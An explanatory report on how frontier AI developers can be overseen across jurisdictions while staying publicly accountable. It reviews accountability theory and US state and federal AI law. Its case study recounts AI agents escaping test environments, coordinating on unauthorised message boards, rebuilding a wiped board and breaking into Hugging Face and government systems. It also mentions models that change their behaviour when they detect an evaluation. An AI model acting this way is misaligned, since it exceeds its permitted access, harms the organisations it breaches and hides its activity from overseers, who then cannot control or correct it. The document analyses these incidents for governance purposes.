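# Overseeing frontier AI developers across many jurisdictions while staying accountable to the public

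## What it means to widen oversight and keep it accountable to the public

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Peter Wills's article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. All have their headquarters in California except Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has a Californian parent company. China has a second cluster, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a few smaller developers work elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in Paris. People use these companies' models almost everywhere, so someone in Nairobi or Lima can lose money or data through a model that a Californian company trained, yet have no vote over the officials who examine that company.

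An overseer is any body with a mandate to examine developers and to demand or recommend changes, whether a national agency, a board or a treaty organisation. If one overseer covers many countries, it may examine each company less closely and become less accountable to the voters it serves.

The word "frontier" at first described models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) used it for highly capable foundation models whose dangerous capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Laws now tend to identify developers by the computing power used in training, revenue or spending. Companies are convenient to oversee anyway, because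 they keep the records, employ the staff and make the decisions.

### Supervision, reach and depth

Supervision leaves more to officials' judgment than a system in which the legislature writes detailed rules and the courts punish breaches. As Wills describes it in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, supervisors can obtain non-public information from a company outside a normal investigation, and they have discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors have both powers. They read internal documents, interview employees at every level, look at new products before release, and can require changes when something worries them. Wills would apply this to AI by banning certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports and help good safety practice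 spread between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

Supervision is attractive because nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write. But it gives officials real power with few fixed rules to judge them by, so Wills accepts it only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. If he is right, holding the overseer to account becomes more important, but also harder. A court can check an official who applies a fixed rule against the rule's text, while judging a supervisor's discretion requires someone who understands the subject.

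**Depth** is how closely an overseer can examine one company. It includes access to models, records, staff and premises, and enough skilled people to use that access. In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Michael Bennett argues that periodic inspections and standard reports cannot keep up with a complex, fast-moving industry, and that officials need to follow one company continuously until they know it well. Access alone may not be enough. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points to recent models that detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it. Full access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and training logs does not solve that problem.

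**Reach** is the set of jurisdictions and companies in which an overseer's findings or orders have effect. A state can extend its reach alone by setting conditions for access to its market that foreign companies find easier to follow everywhere. States can also expand the work of existing international bodies or create new ones. The literature review *International AI Institutions* collects forty-nine proposals for new bodies. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* proposes that Britain act through domestic law. It treats coverage of foreign companies as necessary and advises the government to balance its own reach against its reliance on others.

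That reliance matters because a host authority, the regulator of a country where people use a product or suffer harm from it, cannot send inspectors into a developer's offices abroad unless the state there agrees. It can still fine the developer or close the market to it. The home authority, the regulator where the company has its seat, can send inspectors in without another state's consent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a split in which companies build, independent evaluators check but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

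Deep oversight risks **capture**, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Officials who spend years inside one company come to see problems as its staff do, and some will hope to work there. Wills thinks this risk is especially high where the industry can pay much more than the public sector, as AI developers can.

### Accountability, and to whom

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the usage of politicians, who apply the word to almost anything good.

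Under this definition, publishing a safety report of its own choosing makes a company transparent but does not by itself make it accountable, because no particular forum can question the company. Consultation before a decision doesn't qualify either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot force a change, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that a written record of who decided what provides answerability, but that accountability begins only when the explanation can lead to correction or sanction.

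AI developers answer to an overseer, which must itself answer to someone else. Bovens traces this second relation along a **chain of delegation**, the steps by which power passes from voters to the official who uses it. Voters delegate to a parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants or independent bodies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, with each person or body answering to whoever gave them power.

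For a national agency, the chain of delegation might run from voters to parliament, minister, agency head and inspector. A treaty organisation might add one step by replacing the agency head with a governing board and a secretariat. The bigger change is that a single minister answers for the national agency, while each minister on the board is one voice among many. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a decision. After a shared board makes a bad decision, every government can blame the others. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that delegation works because whoever delegates can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the power back. A government with one seat on a large board can take power back only by persuading others or by leaving.

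So far the forum has been whoever handed over the power, but it could also be the people affected by how that power is used. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, call these the delegation and participation models of who has the right to hold the powerful to account. National elections satisfy both models, because the people who authorise a government are roughly the people who live under it. Beyond the state, the two groups differ. Under the delegation model, the World Bank rightly answers to the governments that fund it, above all the United States, whereas under the participation model it should answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change.

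Grant and Keohane divide delegates into agents, who should do what the principal wants, and trustees, who have discretion and are accountable for performing the duties of their office faithfully. A supervisor of AI developers looks much more like a trustee, so an unpopular decision would not by itself be an abuse of power. This again makes abuse harder to judge.

They then list seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics.

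| Mechanism | Who holds whom to account | Example from Grant and Keohane |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation hold subordinates | The UN Secretary-General's authority |
| Supervisory | States hold a multilateral organisation and its head | The executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
| Fiscal | Funders hold the agency they fund | States withholding their UN dues |
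| Legal | Courts hold officials or agencies | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers hold firms or governments | Capital markets refusing to finance developing countries' governments during financial crises |
| Peer | Organisations hold their counterparts | A marine certification body checking Greenpeace's claims about a Shell oil installation |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public hold an individual or agency | The cost of unilateral action to American "soft power" |

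Keohane's earlier article, *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, listed eight accountability mechanisms, including elections. Grant and Keohane dropped elections from their list, explaining in a note that the electoral mechanism is not relevant to present global institutions.

Accountability to the public is direct when an official or organisation answers to the public itself or to a body the public elects, with no other government or organisation in between. An agency head is directly accountable in this sense if a parliamentary committee can summon them and cut the agency's budget. The World Bank's management is not, however strictly its board of state representatives controls it. Grant and Keohane rate multilateral organisations as more accountable than firms, which at the global level face mostly market and reputational pressure. But these organisations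 answer mainly to powerful states, and the publics inside those states play little part.

Direct accountability is not enough either. Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic states act with bias toward noncitizens, and that the mechanisms that make a government responsive at home can work against outsiders. An American overseer that Congress closely controls could be fully accountable to Americans and still give very little weight to harm in Peru.

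### Dahl's dilemma

The best-known description of this problem comes from a 1994 article by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who called it a democratic dilemma. A larger political unit can deal with important problems that a smaller one can't, but each citizen's say shrinks toward nothing as the unit grows. People in a small unit can have a real say, but the matters they decide may not be very important.

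Dahl was responding to the 1992 opposition to the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. One of his remedies, as Dayican, Denters and van der Kolk report, was to let the larger political unit grow but give citizens significant control over smaller-scale decisions that matter in their daily lives, so that the sense of powerlessness doesn't spread. This helps only in part with AI. A town can decide whether its schools use a chatbot, but the decision to train a frontier model has no comparable small part that a town could decide.

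A shortage of experts can force oversight into a larger unit of government even where nobody wants a larger unit for its own sake. Larsen (2002) describes a Danish debate over merging municipalities. Supporters pointed out that the state had already taken over company tax administration and food control because municipalities could not find the experts. Opponents answered that local democracy would suffer in larger units, and both sides could be right. Examining a frontier AI developer takes rarer skills than inspecting a restaurant kitchen, so the pressure to move oversight to a larger unit should be stronger.

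### Whether an international body can be democratic

In a 1999 essay, Dahl doubted that citizens could control international organisations. He argued that citizens of old, stable democracies already have great difficulty controlling their own governments' foreign policy, so it would be surprising if they could control organisations that many governments run together. *The Past and the Future of Democracy* (Dahl, 1999), a lecture from the same year, lists the minimum requirements for a democracy the size of a country: elected officials with control over policy, frequent and fair elections, free expression, independent sources of information, freedom to form associations, and the extension of these rights to every permanent adult resident. Treaty organisations normally fail to meet the first two.

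Grant and Keohane think the absence of elections can't be fixed simply by holding them, because no global public exists to vote. No legal institution defines such a public, and few people identify with one. In surveys from the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents ranked their continent or the world first among their attachments. Being affected by a decision doesn't settle who belongs to the public either. If it did, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, and anyone who uses software could claim one at a body overseeing AI developers.

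Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix argued in 2006 that the EU's democratic deficit lay in its lack of political contest. Europeans elected a parliament, but those elections were mostly about national disputes, and voters had no real chance to choose between rival leaders or programmes for the Union. This lack of contest matters even if officials make sensible policy, because people work out what they want partly by hearing politicians argue. Officials who never face an opposition cannot know whether their policy is what voters would want after hearing the debate.

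Their opponents were Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik. Majone saw the EU chiefly as a regulator. He held that when a policy makes everyone better off and mainly requires expertise and consistency, interference by elected majorities does harm, and the reason for creating a regulatory body is to make it independent. Clear mandates, published reasons and review by courts should keep it accountable. Moravcsik (2002) objected that critics compared the EU with an ideal parliamentary democracy, when real democracies also insulate central banks, courts and regulators from voters. He found EU procedures "very much in line with the general practice of most modern democracies", in a passage that Grant and Keohane quote.

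Moravcsik's point about comparison seems right. An international AI overseer should be compared with an actual national regulator, and Wills concedes that supervisors sometimes work with limited accountability or oversight. Majone's defence is more limited. It fits the work of finding out what a model can do, where nearly everyone gains from an accurate answer, but not an order to delay a model. The developer's home country then loses revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals, while much of the protection goes to people elsewhere. Majone would leave decisions with winners and losers to elected politicians, and EU law also limits how much discretion the Union may hand to an agency.

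Dahl's lecture also contains the best reason not to treat his scepticism as final. When delegates met in 1787 to write the American constitution, the prevailing view was that popular government could work only in small territories, and a stable one across thirteen states looked almost impossible. It existed by the 1830s, but it required institutions that the old city-republics never had, including an elected national legislature and political parties. Nobody has shown that a comparable invention is impossible above the nation-state, although none exists so far.

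### Which level should do the work

**Subsidiarity** is the principle that a task goes to a higher level of government only when lower levels cannot do it well enough. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union makes this principle law. Outside the areas reserved for the Union alone, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action.

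Rost, drawing on Follesdal, finds two ideas in the principle of subsidiarity. The first is that authority should sit at the lowest level that can use it effectively. The second is that self-government has value even when a higher level would be more efficient. A country might therefore reasonably keep its own regulator even if a higher-level one would work somewhat better.

The economist Wallace Oates worked out the effectiveness side. Suppose every jurisdiction must live under one uniform rule if the task moves up. Call the cost of that uniformity $U$; it grows as preferences differ more from place to place. Let $S$ be the loss from spillovers, the harm or benefit that each jurisdiction ignores because it falls on others, and let $E$ be the savings from doing the work once on a larger scale. Then centralise when

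$$S + E > U.$$

With no spillovers and no savings of scale, local decisions do at least as well as a uniform one.

For frontier AI, both terms on the left look large, because a model built in one country is used in all the others and a second team that repeats the same safety test adds less than the first. $U$ depends on the task. Countries have little reason to disagree about whether a model can help someone break into a power grid, but they have good reason to disagree about how much risk to accept for economic growth. The calculation therefore favours examining models jointly more strongly than it favours making decisions jointly. It does not account for the number of steps of delegation between voters and inspectors.

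### Sixty examiners: an invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 40 jurisdictions each want to examine the same 12 developers, and only 60 people in the world are qualified to do it. If every jurisdiction works alone, they need $40 \times 12 = 480$ examinations, with one qualified person for every eight. If they create one shared body, it needs only 12 examinations, with five people for each. Four regional bodies, each covering ten jurisdictions, would fall in between.

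| Arrangement | Examinations | Examiners for each | Publics sharing an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty separate overseers | 480 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Four regional bodies | 48 | 1.25 | 10 |
| One shared body | 12 | 5 | 40 |

A jurisdiction that assigns an eighth of one person's time to a developer can read what the company publishes and send it some questions. If forty jurisdictions pool that time, their shared body has five full-time people, who can interview the company's staff, run their own tests and notice when two documents contradict each other. The shared body can therefore examine the developer in far more depth than the fortyfold increase in staff time suggests, and the developer deals with one examination instead of forty.

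The last column shows the drawbacks of having forty publics share one overseer. If a simple majority of the governments can remove its head, a parliament that has lost confidence in the head must persuade its own government and twenty others to support removal. If removal must be unanimous, the government of a developer's home country can block it alone. The industry also has only one body to capture, and there is no second examiner to catch a danger that body misses.

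Mutual recognition, an agreement to accept another jurisdiction's examination in place of one's own, ends duplication but adds little depth unless the experts also move to where the examinations take place. Suppose all 12 developers are based in three of the forty jurisdictions, and the other 37 accept the findings of those three. The number of examinations falls to 12 again. But if the examiners stay where they are, the three home authorities have only four and a half people between them, or three-eighths of a person per examination. People in the other 37 jurisdictions also depend on officials whom they cannot question or remove.

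### Four questions for any real arrangement

Real arrangements seldom come with a table like that one. But you can see the same trade-off in the answers to four questions, whether the overseer examines AI developers, banks, auditors or airlines.

1. Who can examine the company, and what can they compel it to hand over, change or stop?
2. How did the overseer's reach grow: through a treaty, through the pull of a large market, or through agreements between home and host authorities?
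3. What depth remained after that, in access and in skilled people for each company?
4. Who can question, correct or remove the overseer, and how many steps from the voters do they stand?

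## The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI agents: one developer, many overseers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers share models. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that outside investigators found more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

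A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The company later apologised for this and other breaches of Australian government websites (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

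Anthropic had similar accidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### Who learned what, and when

Much of what happened in Australia became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's papers. On 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged by date. OpenAI (2026) itself announced its part in the Hugging Face attack and added detail in a technical report in August. The record is thinner for Washington and Brussels, consisting mainly of a senator's request, covered in AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026),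 and remarks by the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

| 2026 | Who learned, disclosed or asked for what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI engineers see unauthorised traffic and miss its wider significance | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, and nobody notices | Information Age |
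| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI's technical report |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI's technical report |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | OpenAI |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare breach | Information Age |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Information Age |
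| 10 September | Senator Chris Van Hollen asks OpenAI to give US cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models | AP |
| 19 September | The Australian prime minister's office, AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | Information Age |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells Australians | The Straits Times |
| 6 November | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and which happened in Europe | ECO |

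Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

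The Medicare breach took much longer to surface. The prime minister's office heard of it after 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to write to Services Australia, and another nine passed within the Australian government. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach at the time.

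### What each overseer could demand

The Australian parliament got the fullest public answers when its joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Australian committees can summon witnesses, but a summons has little force against someone who stays in the United States.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Kwon said OpenAI delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The committee could put all this on the public record, but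 it had no way to check his account against OpenAI's files.

The Australian government also reviewed its own handling of the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several other agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that these included Services Australia, which had overlooked the email. The government published the 18 recommendations but not the findings, so Australians learned the detailed sequence of events from the papers that Payman had requested. This was direct public accountability, because a minister had to produce the documents when an elected senator asked for them. Australians had no comparable way to get OpenAI's internal emails.

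In the United States, OpenAI's home jurisdiction, Congress can compel answers by subpoena, but it began with letters. House members asked for OpenAI's internal incident logs by 24 August and received some of them on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. His letter contained 16 detailed questions and a request for records, with a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

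A company can decline a request like the chairman's letter without penalty unless a subpoena follows. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the report the company had already published. It is unclear whether the subcommittee received its answers by the deadline. Van Hollen's request on 10 September is more worrying because, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a senator still thought the federal cybersecurity agencies lacked the information to assess the company's models.

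The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, has stronger tools because it can order companies to produce documents and answer questions in writing. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It is unclear whether the FTC has used its compulsory powers on this matter.

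The European Commission can fine a company that does not answer its requests for information, but it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European association of small technology firms that called Europe's response to the attack "silence". The Commission's questions of 6 November were much more specific than its earlier, general ones. They also covered how the two companies had changed their risk assessment and security, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

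Virkkunen said the Commission asked these questions because, although the companies had sent the incident reports that EU law requires, it had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described the earlier requests as questions about outside testing and monitoring, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that they already concerned the summer's incidents, and that the Commission sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

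Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research activities, and OpenAI's agents were running in internal evaluations when they attacked Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). If that argument fails, Europe's overseer could examine a model on sale but not an unreleased one that had broken into a European company.

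The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had the widest reach of any overseer but no power to demand anything, including a reply from OpenAI. It devoted its first thematic brief, on 21 September, to the OpenAI incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that humans could keep control of more capable systems. Such a warning can inform every government at once, including those with no staff to investigate.

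### Six days inside the company

The outsiders who saw the most had no public mandate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. If all three were there throughout, they had eighteen working days between them to make sense of those 70,000 messages and files. They published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

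OpenAI gave the investigators access and set the limits of their investigation. It asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. METR took no payment for the work. The investigators did not review OpenAI's own investigation. They also did not establish when the company learned of the agents' unauthorised behaviour, which is the first thing an overseer would want to know when deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent.

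Hawley complained that they could not query the model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Both can be true, since those exceptions may be large. Democratic Representative Greg Casar objected to the whole arrangement, telling Altman that "six days of supervised access is not public release".

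His criticism is fair, but having no investigators in August would have been worse. The public would have had only OpenAI's account of how its agents behaved, and Hawley, whose letter drew on the three investigators' findings, would have had less to ask about. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants independent researchers to go further and trace such misbehaviour to its causes in training, with deep access and, for a full investigation, weeks or months to work.

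### Answering afterwards and acting in time

You could read this as accountability working without a world regulator. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI explained its conduct, several forums questioned it, and at least one passed judgment when the chair of the Australian committee called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". A senior executive flew to another country and apologised. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently notify at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

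No fine or order against OpenAI over the incidents seems to have become public anywhere by early December. HeadTopics reports that Albanese called the Medicare hack minor and that OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

More oversight may follow. Australia's government intends to introduce legislation in 2027 to create a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. Albanese presented mandatory incident reporting as settled, although the review had recommended only that the government "consider" it. Bloomberg reported in early December that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only requests for information. In the United States, the Democrats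 won both houses of Congress in November and from January will control the committees that can issue subpoenas. Their oversight agenda includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

This favourable reading also depends heavily on OpenAI's choice to speak. Without its email of 10 September, there might have been no Australian review, no apology and no planned regulator.

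The less favourable reading is that no forum outside the company had both the facts and the power to act in time, and the dates support this reading. Hugging Face could revoke credentials but could not shut down the agents. Australia did not know of the breach of its own portal for almost three months. The Commission could not yet impose fines in July, and in November it was still asking how many incidents there had been. Congress had the power to compel answers throughout but sent letters instead. METR and Redwood saw the evidence only after the attack and could respond only by publishing.

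But acting in time is hard, and OpenAI also failed to do it, despite having complete access to its own systems and full authority over them. Its engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when the company wiped the agents' message board and restarted its evaluations, the agents built a new board within days. A supervisor based at OpenAI might have asked harder questions about the traffic, or might have accepted the engineers' view of it.

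In the Medicare case, a reporting law could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It could not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a duty to report starts when the company knows about a breach, and OpenAI had not yet found this one. Shortening that first period would mean searching the company's records sooner, which is a large task. Information Age reports that in the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 dedicated processors, at more than half a million US dollars a day. By comparison, the Commission's AI safety team had 38 people in July.

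An overseer of that size could not repeat such a search. It could set the terms of the company's search and check samples of the results, which takes far fewer people. But its staff would have to work from OpenAI's own records, which the company's home authority can reach most easily.

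## The United States: state laws and a proposed federal overseer

Most of the leading developers would have an American home authority, but no federal agency has a mandate to examine them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind only on a voluntary basis. Three states have passed frontier AI laws, and federal policymakers have argued for a year and a half about whether to override them.

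### Three state laws with national effect

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Such a company must publish a report on each new frontier model at release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

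New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has told its officials to study whether private verifiers could work, but has not yet required anything of developers. California adopted laws on AI auditors in September 2026.

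Each law formally binds companies only toward one state, but market incentives extend its effects far beyond that state, without any treaty or agreement between regulators. A developer trains one model for everybody, so it would make little sense to keep a safety framework for Californians and none for Texans. Once the framework is on the company's website, anyone can read it. An auditor hired to satisfy Illinois law examines the same safety practices that people in Nairobi depend on.

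State laws provide only limited oversight, though. California receives documents and incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't give its officials the right to enter a developer's offices or test an unreleased model. Accountability is also uneven, because Californians elect the attorney general who enforces SB 53, while Texans, whom the law can also help or harm, have no vote on the law or the official.

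### From a moratorium to a floor

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Stricter state rules stay in force if the federal law sets a minimum standard (a floor), but not if it sets a maximum (a ceiling).

The first federal proposals would have removed state AI rules without replacing them. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, House majority leader Steve Scalise wanted to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Public Citizen, a consumer group, responded that Congress should set national protections as a minimum that states could exceed, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).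 Scalise's attempt also failed, and the White House and its allies then turned to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS' *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Because a president cannot repeal a state statute, the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends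 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed the Great American AI Act in a 269-page discussion draft. It would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies develop models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. CAISI would have overseen these requirements with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

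Many Democrats and safety groups disliked the exchange, and the three-year preemption drew "immediate pushback" (Roll Call, 2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned the current floor into a federal ceiling. Democrat Ted Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption.

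In July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions separately as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its preemption clause is narrower, covering only transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. This won some support, including from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, as a release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases shows. But the new clause has no end date. That should worry Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, even more, since he objected in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

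Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The elections changed who would write the bill, because from January Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

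H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so someone will have to reintroduce it. Trahan would still need Republican votes, because ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. None of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December expected a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State legislatures may well act first, because Democrats also took full control of six more states.

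### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July text is the most complete design for an American overseer so far, and whatever Trahan introduces next will probably build on it. It sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and AI spending. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
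|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; report on risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

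Companies in every tier must have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Because a company must pass both financial tests to move up, one that spends billions on training and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier, which requires no audit. The official in charge may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the bill also requires the official to account for more efficient training methods, which make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing power.

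Each year, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, even if that framework is poor. A verifier, which the bill calls an **independent verification organisation**, must judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

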